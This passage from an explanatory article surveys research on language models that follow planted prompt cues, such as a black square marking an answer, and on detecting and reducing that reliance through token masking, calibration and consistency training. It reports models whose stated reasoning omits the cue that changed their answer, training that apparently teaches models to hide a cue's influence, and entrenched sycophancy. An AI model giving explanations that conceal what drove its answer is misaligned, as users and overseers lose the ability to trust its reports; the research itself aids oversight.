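| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 15.8% | 17.1% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13.9% | 0.6% | 14.7% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 3.1% | 22.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 1.1% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Grok-2 | 25.7% | 3.9% | 19.7% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
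| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 1.6% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The reasoning models' explanations cited the black square as an influence far more often than the ordinary models' did. The reasoning models' rates have margins of error of 5 to 7 points, too small to explain the gap. Chua and Evans report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate of the ordinary models, at 3%, although Grok-2's rate is slightly higher in their appendix.

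Training a model to reason did not consistently stop it from following the square. DeepSeek-R1 switched less often than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, but Gemini's reasoning model switched more often than the ordinary Gemini. The switching rates of QwQ and the ordinary Qwen model were within each other's margins of error.

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of questions on which a model followed the square without mentioning it. Gemini's reasoning model switched its answer on 21.6% of questions, and its explanation left out the square in 65% of those cases, which comes to 14.0% of all questions, compared with 15.0% for the ordinary Gemini. The shares were also close for QwQ (13.1%) and the ordinary Qwen model (13.8%), but DeepSeek-R1's was much lower than DeepSeek-V3's, at 9.6% against 20.2%. So in two of the three pairs, someone checking the explanations would have missed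 the square's influence on about as many questions with the reasoning model as with the ordinary one.

The admission rates may be slightly too low because they count switches that happened by chance, when the model had no influence to admit. The effect is largest for QwQ. If all its chance changes had gone to the marked option, they would make up a quarter of its switches, and its admission rate for the remaining switches would be about 23% instead of 17%. The true correction is probably smaller, because random changes can also go to unmarked options.

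A model's explanation might also cite the square when it had no effect on the answer. Among the responses the judge counted as admissions, the answer had switched in 68% of cases for DeepSeek-R1, 88% for Gemini's reasoning model and 87% for QwQ. The higher admission rates therefore don't come only from longer explanations that mention everything in the prompt. Asking the ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning did not significantly raise their admission rates.

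When the cue was a white square instead of a black one, the gap between reasoning and ordinary models in how often they admitted using it remained. However, nine of the ten models switched their answers less often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched half as often. The black square could have had a stronger effect because it was familiar from training or because it was easier to see on the page.

Chua and Evans suspect that training explains why reasoning models admit using the cue more often than ordinary models do. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model, which scores whole responses by how much people would like them. DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers, whatever the reasoning said. To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4o judge pairs of responses that gave the same answer, one admitting the cue and one not. With the black square, GPT-4o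 chose the response that didn't admit the cue in 86% of decided comparisons for Gemini's reasoning model and 95% for QwQ. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for reward models that the researchers could not access.

### Other kinds of hint

Other studies of explanations mostly use hints that point straight to an answer, with no pattern for the model to learn, so the rates at which models acknowledge those hints don't apply directly to planted cues. The best known is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. These figures average six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, data attached to the question and a leaked answer key. Only one of the six, a symbol marking the correct answers in the demonstrations,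 was a planted cue.

In Chua and Evans's tests, the three reasoning models' explanations mentioned the influence of a Stanford professor's opinion two to three times as often as that of the black square. DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned the professor's influence 59% of the time. The researchers speculate that a model may treat an expert's opinion as a more acceptable reason to give.

Measured acknowledgment rates also depend on how the hints are worded and how the responses are scored. Young used the same six categories of hint as Anthropic, but put none of the hints in demonstrations, and found an acknowledgment rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, the judging was broader, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the two studies. Across all 12 models in Young's study, the acknowledgment rate for the same influenced responses was 69.7%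 under one judging method and 82.6% under another.

Imran and colleagues, who also used the black square, count any text that would make no sense without the cue as acknowledging it. A response containing only "the square is beside legitimacy" would pass their test but fail Chua and Evans's. Imran and colleagues note that their rule probably overstates how much a reader who didn't already know the cue would notice.

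The result also depends on which part of the response the judge reads. Many reasoning models write a long working text and then a short final answer. Young searched both parts for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword is weaker evidence than a clear statement that the model used the hint, but the gap is large enough to matter to users who see only the final answer.

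### Is following the square a mistake?

Some explanations in Chua and Evans's tests give a reason for choosing the option marked with a square. Gemini's reasoning model treated the square as an instruction about which option to pick. It wrote that "the user wants me to follow the format of the examples" and then chose the marked option "even though my calculation shows (A) is correct".

DeepSeek-R1 treated the square more like an answer key, taking it as the user's note of the correct answer and writing, "I need to figure out why." QwQ did something similar with the campaign question. It first chose "participation" as the best fit, then noted the square and wrote that there might be "a different perspective here that I'm missing". It then argued that yard signs show public support and so give a candidate legitimacy. The response acknowledges the square's influence, but QwQ apparently looked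 for this argument only after noting the mark.

The prompt gives some support to both readings. Every demonstration fits the rule "choose the marked option", and no text explains what the square means or warns that it may be wrong. Chua and colleagues added text to three of their other cues to make clear that the suggested answer was not necessarily correct, but they don't list the squares among them.

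Treating the square as evidence can even be rational. Suppose a model starts with no opinion about how reliable the square is. After the square has marked the right option four times out of four, a standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, gives it a 5/6 chance of being right again. If it is wrong, it could be beside any of three wrong options, each with a probability of 1/18. Seeing the square therefore multiplies the odds for the marked option, compared with the model's own choice, by

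(5/6) / (1/18) = 15.

If a model gave its own choice a probability of 60% and the marked option 20%, it should now favour the marked option by 5 to 1. If it gave them 97% and 1% instead, it should keep its own choice, which the odds still favour by more than 6 to 1.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested an extreme case in which the questions and options were random words and one option was arbitrarily labelled correct. When the labelled option was in the same position in all five demonstrations and in the test question, some models chose it more than 95% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-OSS cited the earlier answers in its reasoning, Qwen3-8B used the pattern without mentioning it, and Gemma-3-27B used it only inconsistently. Using the pattern was arguably not a mistake, because it was the only information the models had.

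The campaign question is different because its content points to an answer. The prompt's request to "answer this final question" suggests that the user wants the correct answer, since a user who only wanted the marked option would have no need to ask. The demonstrations also suggest this, because all their labels are correct by content. Gemini's explanation identifies (A) as correct, but the model then chooses another option. If the user had put the square in the wrong place by accident, they would get a wrong answer that the model could have avoided.

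The switching rates also suggest that these models didn't simply treat the task as choosing the marked option. A model that always did so would have switched on nearly every question, but the three reasoning models switched on only 13% to 22% of them. They must have resolved the conflict differently from one question to the next.

An explanation that leaves out the square need not be deceptive. In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that people also leave out many of the factors behind their decisions. But such an explanation still doesn't help someone who needs to know why the answer is wrong.

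Following the square is therefore most reasonable when the model can't work out the answer and says it is relying on the square. It is hardest to defend when the model has already found the right answer. If the square seems to be an instruction, the model can still give its own answer and mention the conflict.

### Telling a misread task from a deliberate choice

A model might choose the marked option because it infers that the user wants that option. Or it might infer that the user wants the correct answer, identify that answer, and choose the marked option anyway. We can't tell from the explanations which is more common, because most switched responses don't mention the square's influence, and the ones that do may not be typical.

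The most direct test is to give the same prompt with and without a sentence saying that the squares may be wrong and the answer should depend only on the question. A model that had misread the task should stop following the square when the sentence is included. If a model still follows the square on questions it can otherwise solve, misunderstanding is a much weaker explanation.

One of Chua and Evans's other cues comes close to this. They included the final question among the demonstrations, with a wrong label, warned that some labels might be wrong, and then asked the question again. DeepSeek-R1 switched to the wrong label on 9.5% of questions, Gemini's reasoning model on 21.8% and QwQ on 15.4%, not far from their rates with the black square. The warning did not eliminate the effect, but copying a label is different from following a mark, so these results do not show how much a warning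 about squares would help.

Experimenters could also ask the model for two answers, the correct option and the option that the pattern in the examples selects. If the model gives the right answer to the first request, the square has not changed its judgement of which option is correct. The square may have changed that judgement if the model gives the marked option for both. This design can't by itself show whether a model misread the task or deliberately chose the marked option, because it would identify the correct option in either case. Asking for both answers also draws attention to the square, which may change the behaviour under study.

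Question difficulty helps to show whether a model treats the square as evidence or as an instruction. An experimenter can ask each question several times without a cue and sort the questions by how consistently the model gets them right. The model should switch answers mostly on questions where it was unsure if it treats the square as evidence, but on easy questions too if it treats the square as an instruction. This test requires only the final answers, so it also works when the explanation never mentions the square.

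## How to detect and reduce reliance on a planted cue

To check whether a model relies on a suspected cue, a prompt writer can delete the cue and ask again. If the answer changes, the writer can leave the cue out or add demonstrations in which it appears with the other label. Unnoticed cues are a harder problem, but developers can train a model to answer the same way with and without certain cues, and the effect partly carries over to cues not used in training. However, this training can teach the model to stop mentioning a cue that still affects its answers.

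### Masking one token at a time

Tang and colleagues tried to detect the cues in their own prompts by masking each token and measuring how the result changed. If *P*₋ᵢ is the prompt with token *i* masked, the token's importance for an answer *y* is

importance(*i*) = *p*(*y* | *P*, *x*) − *p*(*y* | *P*₋ᵢ, *x*).

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 70% for the hostile review that mentions Mill Street. If masking "Mill" lowers this to 45%, the word has an importance of 25 points for "positive". If masking "dull" instead raises the probability to 80%, "dull" has an importance of −10 points.

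The approach comes from LIME, a method for explaining a model's predictions. LIME masks many random subsets of the tokens and fits a simple formula to the results:

*p*(*y*) ≈ β₀ + β₁*z*₁ + … + βₙ*z*ₙ,

where *z*ᵢ is 1 if token *i* is present and 0 if it is masked. The fitted number βᵢ is the token's score.

Tang and colleagues used film reviews from SST-2 to compare the cue word's average score with the scores of the two most important other words. The models gave the cue considerable weight on the conflict test set, and the researchers call the method promising. But they already knew which word to look for, and they did not measure how often someone who didn't know the cue would find it, or how often a harmless word in a clean prompt would look suspicious.

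A high score shows that the answer depends on a token in this prompt. That dependence may be appropriate, since a word like "dull" ought to affect the answer, so a person still has to judge which words bear on the task. The model also may not have learned the link from the demonstrations, because a word can favour a label on its own. Repeating the measurement with the cue removed from the demonstrations would show whether the link came from them.

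A low score doesn't prove a token is harmless either. The Mill Street sentence appears in two demonstrations, and masking a word in one leaves the other copy intact. Tang and colleagues found that a single cued demonstration could cause a large drop, so the remaining copy might be enough to keep the model using the shortcut. Masking every copy of a repeated phrase together avoids this problem.

Bastings and colleagues measured how well such methods find planted tokens in BERT models fine-tuned on altered data. They planted three kinds of cue: a single token, a token that counted only if another token was also present, and a pair of tokens whose order determined the label. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, as a range across three datasets. The gradient method scores a token by how strongly a small change in its internal representation would affect the output.

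| Planted cue | LIME | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | 98–100% | 99% |
| Token that needs another token | 59–88% | 87–99% |
| Ordered pair | 71–78% | 96–100% |

LIME was nearly perfect at finding single-token cues but missed many two-token cues. The gradient method did better on BERT, but on an older type of network it found only about half the planted tokens in six of the nine tests. It also needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

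LIME requires only the model's outputs, but many of them. Its results improved considerably when Bastings and colleagues increased the number of masked versions of a text from 100 to 1,000, but further increases helped little. Running that many versions is practical when the experimenter can read the label probabilities directly. It would take a lot of compute with a reasoning model, which has to generate a long response for every masked version and may change its answer by chance.

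Another approach examines the model's internal activity. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names as cues in film reviews and traced how the names affected the prediction. Early layers of the model enriched the representation of the name, and later attention heads used it to change the output. A detection method based on those heads separated cues from other words better than the alternatives tested. The model also began to form its prediction before it had processed the whole text.

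### When the cue is unknown or spread out

Biblical style is harder to detect than a repeated sentence because it is spread across many tokens. If a review contains "thou", "hath" and "verily", masking any one of them leaves the style recognisable, so each word may get a low importance score even if the style determines the answer. Bastings and colleagues tested only cues made of particular words because they doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

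A topic is also spread over many words. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on reviews in which certain topics were correlated with certain ratings, then tried to remove the association by masking the ten words most closely tied to each topic. Across eight topics, the average size of the bias fell only from 4.9 to 4.4 points, and for two topics it increased. The remaining words were apparently still enough to identify the topic.

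In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to rely on none of these. When the researchers knew which cue to look for, methods that highlight parts of an image could reveal the tag and the stripes, but were less reliable for the blur. These methods also highlighted a cue when the model did not use it.

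They then asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. Participants who had not heard about possible cues could not detect the faulty models with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. For those who had, only one kind helped, and only when the cue was visible. That kind measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, so it cannot suggest a cue that nobody has thought of.

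*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and argues more optimistically that some of them may be effective. Both papers concern cues learned in training, but the difficulty applies to prompts too, because a list of important words is useful only if someone can recognise the pattern behind them.

A prompt writer who suspects that the source of the texts is acting as a cue can test for this without knowing which features distinguish the sources. Suppose the favourable reviews all came from one website and the hostile ones from another. The writer can build a second prompt that takes favourable reviews from the second website and hostile ones from the first. A model that judges opinions should give mostly the same answers to both prompts, while a model that has learned the websites' styles instead should give different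 ones.

### Removing or balancing the cue

The simplest remedy is to delete a known cue from the demonstrations. Controls run by Tang and colleagues suggest that this works, because a cue that appeared only in the test inputs had little effect. A prompt writer therefore doesn't need to remove the cue from new inputs.

Deleting the cue only from the inputs is less safe, because cued demonstrations can also make a model favour the target label even on inputs without the cue. People can poison demonstrations deliberately, so examples from untrusted sources need the same checks as carelessly chosen ones.

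Some cues, such as food in a restaurant review, can't be removed because they are part of the content, but the writer can make them appear equally often with both labels. For the Mill Street sentence, this takes four demonstrations: a favourable and a hostile review with the sentence, and one of each without it. The sentence then carries no information about the label. Two suspected cues give eight combinations of label and cues, so balancing more cues quickly lengthens the prompt.

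If suitable counterexamples don't exist, a language model can write them. For their fine-tuning data, Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT insert a topic into reviews without changing the sentiment. For example, ChatGPT added a sentence about a zoo's small cafe with limited choices to a disappointed review of the zoo. Adding such reviews until the labels were balanced reduced the average bias from 4.9 to 2.7 points, much more than masking did.

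There is less evidence for balancing in prompts, and it is mixed. Si and colleagues found that counterexamples moved GPT-3 only partly towards the intended task. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 still had some topic bias with balanced demonstrations. Balancing removes the prompt's evidence for a shortcut, but it cannot remove a preference the model already had.

Adding more demonstrations at random gives some protection against accidental cues. Suppose there are 100 irrelevant features, each present in half of all texts regardless of the label. The probability that one of them perfectly separates the labels of *k* demonstrations, in either direction, is

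2 × (1/2)*ᵏ*.

With four demonstrations this is 1/8, so 12 or 13 of the 100 features would do so by accident. With sixteen it is 1/32,768, and probably none would. The calculation only loosely fits Tang and colleagues' finding that longer prompts generally reduced the drop, since their cue was planted, not accidental. Random selection also doesn't help if the source is skewed, because every added demonstration will then support the same shortcut.

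### Stating the task and asking for reasoning

Si and colleagues found that a written instruction about which feature matters helped an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model but hardly affected the base model. Warnings about a cue seem to be less dependable. Chua and colleagues warned in several of their prompts that the suggested answer might be wrong. GPT-3.5 still had a biased reasoning rate of 36% when a demonstration gave the wrong answer to the same question, and 67% when the prompt contained an argument for a wrong option. They did not report results for the same prompts without the warnings, so the warnings may have helped somewhat.

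*SpurLens* (2025) tested more specific warnings on models that process images as well as text. One warning listed features that might mislead the model, and another named the feature already known to mislead it most. Neither removed the gap in performance between images with and without the misleading feature. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote over differently worded prompts didn't remove it either.

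Reasoning has helped in other tests. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025), chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 67% to 80.25% on problems designed to expose misleading associations from pretraining. In the same paper, demonstrations helped with complex causal questions but often introduced new spurious correlations into a test of logical deduction. Reasoning also helped PaLM with Hindsight Neglect, but the reasoning models that Chua and Evans tested still followed the black square on 13% to 22% of questions. Reasoning seems to help most when the model could not otherwise do the intended task.

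A prompt can also include an explanation with each demonstration. For "Two hours of wooden acting", the explanation might be that the reviewer criticises the performances. This gives the model a reason for the label that is unrelated to Mill Street. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) compared this method with one that also explains why someone might choose each of the other labels. In the second method, the model writes a case for every label before it picks one.

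They gave GPT-4o eight demonstrations from ordinary datasets or, for ANLI, from an earlier round of the same dataset. They then tested it on ordinary and challenging inputs. GPT-4o also wrote the explanations. The table gives its accuracy, averaged over four random selections of demonstrations and test inputs.

| Test set | No explanations | Correct label explained | Every label explained |
|---|---|---|---|
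| SNLI (ordinary inference) | 91.0% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| HANS (word overlap) | 88.1% | 86.4% | 88.9% |
| ANLI, third round (adversarial inference) | 61.6% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| QQP (ordinary question pairs) | 83.7% | 82.8% | 78.9% |
| PAWS (misleading question pairs) | 65.2% | 63.8% | 70.9% |

Explaining only the correct label helped on ANLI but not on HANS or PAWS, the two sets that directly target word overlap. Explaining every label raised accuracy on PAWS by 5.7 points but lowered it on QQP by 4.8. Almost half of the reduction in the gap between PAWS and QQP therefore came from worse performance on ordinary questions.

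Honda and Oka found evidence that explanations help with some difficult inputs. They did not plant cues in the demonstrations, so their results don't show that a model would ignore a sentence that always appeared with one label. Explanations might help with such a cue only if they refer to the input's content, because a model could imitate an explanation that cites the cue.

### Calibration corrects a different fault

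Calibration corrects a model's general preference for some labels by adjusting the label probabilities. In the version developed by Zhao and colleagues, the experimenter puts "N/A" in place of the test input, records the label probabilities, and divides the model's later probabilities by them.

This can remove a general lean towards the target label without removing the effect of the cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt with cued demonstrations gives "positive" a probability of 60% for "N/A", 55% for a hostile review without the Mill Street sentence, and 80% for a hostile review with it. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and rescaling lowers "positive" to about 45% for the review without the sentence, which corrects that answer, but only to about 73% for the review with it, which is still labelled positive.

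Adding the Mill Street sentence to "N/A" would also capture the cue's effect, but this requires knowing the cue, and deleting the cue would then be simpler.

Jang and colleagues designed In-Context Calibration to correct the "demonstration shortcut", their term for a model's reliance on the familiar meanings of words in the demonstrations. This is nearly the opposite of learning a false pairing from the demonstrations, so the method is less relevant to planted cues than the term suggests. In their example, GPT-J had to assign an article about video games to one of four news categories. The correct answer was "technology", but the model chose "business" when the demonstrations were full of business vocabulary and "sports" when they were full of sports vocabulary, although the labels and their order were the same.

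In-Context Calibration divides the model's probability for each label by an estimate of how much the demonstrations' vocabulary favours that label:

score(*y*) = *p*(*y* | *x*, all demonstrations) / average over *i* of [½ *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ, the others) + ½ *p*(*y* | shuffled *x*ᵢ, the others)].

The method uses each demonstration *x*ᵢ in turn as the test input, with the others as the prompt. It does this once with the original text and once with the words in random order, which keeps each word's meaning but removes the grammar. The answer is the label with the highest score.

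Across 27 datasets, this raised GPT-J's average F1 score, with every label weighted equally, from 0.48 to 0.60. When Jang and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary number strings, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.49, so the method helped the model learn new pairings from the prompt. They did not test it with planted cues, and there is little reason to expect it to help there. If it strengthens a model's use of pairings in general, it might even strengthen the link between the cue and the label.

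### Training a model to give the same answer

Developers can also reduce a model's tendency to follow cues by changing its weights. Harutyunyan and colleagues had some success with this in a small network trained on bird photographs. For language models, Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training, which has three steps. The developer asks the model a question without any cue and saves its response, including the reasoning. The developer then adds a cue to the question, pointing to a randomly chosen option. Finally, fine-tuning teaches the model to give the saved response to the cued question by minimising

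loss = −log *p*(saved response | question with cue).

The method needs no correct answers, because the target is whatever the model wrote without the cue. The cue has to point to a random option, because if it always pointed to a wrong one, the model could learn another shortcut, avoiding the marked option.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on about 10,000 such pairs, half with written reasoning and half with direct answers, and added the same number of ordinary instruction-following examples. The only cue in training was a user's suggestion, worded in many ways, that a particular answer might be right. They then tested the model on new questions and other cues. As a control, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on uncued questions paired with its own responses. The table gives biased reasoning rates, averaged over eight training runs for the fine-tuned models.

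| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Black squares | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Hindsight Neglect | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Wrong label for the same question | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |

After consistency training taught the model to ignore users' suggestions, it also followed black squares less often, although it had seen none in training. It improved by 31 points, but the control improved by 18, so consistency training added only 13. On Hindsight Neglect, the control improved by 1 point and consistency training added another 8.

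It's unclear why the control had such a large effect on the squares. The saved responses came from prompts without demonstrations, so the extra training may have made the model rely less on demonstrations in general.

Consistency training also reduced the errors that are hardest for a reader to catch, in which biased reasoning is internally consistent and supports the wrong answer. Chua and colleagues found that such reasoning made up 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to MMLU questions before the training and 15.1% after it.

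Accuracy on uncued questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as in the control. The training did not make answers more stable when the researchers reworded a question. Training with only one wording of the user's suggestion, instead of varied cues, produced a much smaller improvement on other cues.

A model can also learn to ignore parts of a prompt that it should use. On tasks that ask a model to repeat a user's mistakes exactly, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* states this concern in its title. A model that learns to ignore marks beside an answer may also ignore them when the user explains that they are reliable.

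### Matching rates to avoid hiding the cue

The saved response in Chua and colleagues' method never mentions the cue, because it was generated from a question without one. Fine-tuning therefore penalises the model for mentioning the cue as well as for following it. A model might learn to leave the cue out of its explanation while still relying on it.

Imran and colleagues developed Rate Matching Consistency Training to avoid this problem. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own responses, and the reward depends only on the final answer. The model answers the same question many times with the cue and many times without it. Let *p*(cue) be the share of cued responses that choose the suggested option and *p*(ref) the share without the cue. For each cued response, *T* is 1 if it chooses that option and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

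*r* = −(*p*(cue) − *p*(ref)) × (*T* − *p*(cue)).

Suppose the model chooses the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that chooses this option gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14, so the model learns to choose the option less often. The reward is zero once the two rates match. If the cued rate fell below 5%, the signs would reverse, so the model would not learn to avoid the option altogether. Responses with the same final answer get the same reward, whether they discuss the square or ignore it.

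Some prompts have no cue-free version to use as the reference. Multiple-choice options, for example, always have some order. A developer could instead train the model towards its average rate across several orders.

Imran and colleagues compared the two methods on OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models with one cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested them on very difficult questions with this cue and five others, including black squares. Both methods reduced how often the models switched to the suggested answer on the training cue, and the older method reduced it more.

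On the other five cues, the two methods reduced Llama's average switching about equally. For GPT OSS, rate matching reduced it, but the older method had no clear effect on the average, mainly because it made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had inserted earlier in the conversation.

The methods differed more clearly in what the models wrote. Among responses that had switched to the suggested answer, the older method substantially reduced mentions of the cue in both models, on the training cue and on average across the others. Control training without cues kept mentions near their original level, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the reduction. Rate matching caused no significant decrease on any of the five other cues, and GPT OSS mentioned the black squares more often than before. However, GPT OSS mentioned the training cue less, so rewarding only the final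 answer doesn't guarantee that explanations stay informative.

Some of the lost mentions may have a less worrying explanation. If training removes most of the switches that the cue caused, a larger share of the remaining ones will have happened by chance, and those responses have no influence to mention. But this can't easily explain the results for GPT OSS, where the older method reduced mentions on the other cues without reducing the average rate of switching. More likely, the model had learned to hide the cue's influence. Chua and colleagues could hardly have seen this effect with the squares, because GPT-3.5 never mentioned the squares' influence to begin with.

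Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, whereas the older method needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. But rate matching uses much more computing power per question, because it sampled 128 responses to each question with the cue and 128 without it, or 16,384 responses in total.

### When the answer without the cue is also wrong

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well when the cue is absent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when a model already has a fault. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance went with high ratings, then reversed this relation in the test. The models learned this shortcut through training, not from a prompt.

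They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five of them, the model generates its own training labels, for instance by choosing the answer it is most confident in or by revising a first draft. These methods had no systematic effect, reducing reliance on the shortcut in 50% of 173 runs.

Chua and colleagues' method reduced errors by 13.2 points on average, with reductions in 14 of 20 runs. A related method, which trains the model's internal activity to be the same with and without a cue, increased errors by 9.5 points on average, with reductions in 6 of 20 runs. Neither result was statistically significant. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time.

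The clearest harm involved sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. Africa and Mani first trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it. When tested, the models also confirmed wrong answers. Chua and colleagues' method then increased this behaviour by 10 points on average, although not in every run, and the method based on internal activity increased it by 18.8 points. Chua and colleagues had found the opposite, but they started with an ordinary model. Africa and Mani's models were already so sycophantic that their saved responses often contained the fault the training was meant to remove.

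The same problem could arise with planted cues if the supposedly clean prompt contains an unnoticed pattern. Suppose a developer removes the black squares but leaves the correct answer at (A) in every demonstration. The model's saved responses may then favour (A) because of its position, and training would teach the model to keep giving those answers when the squares are present.
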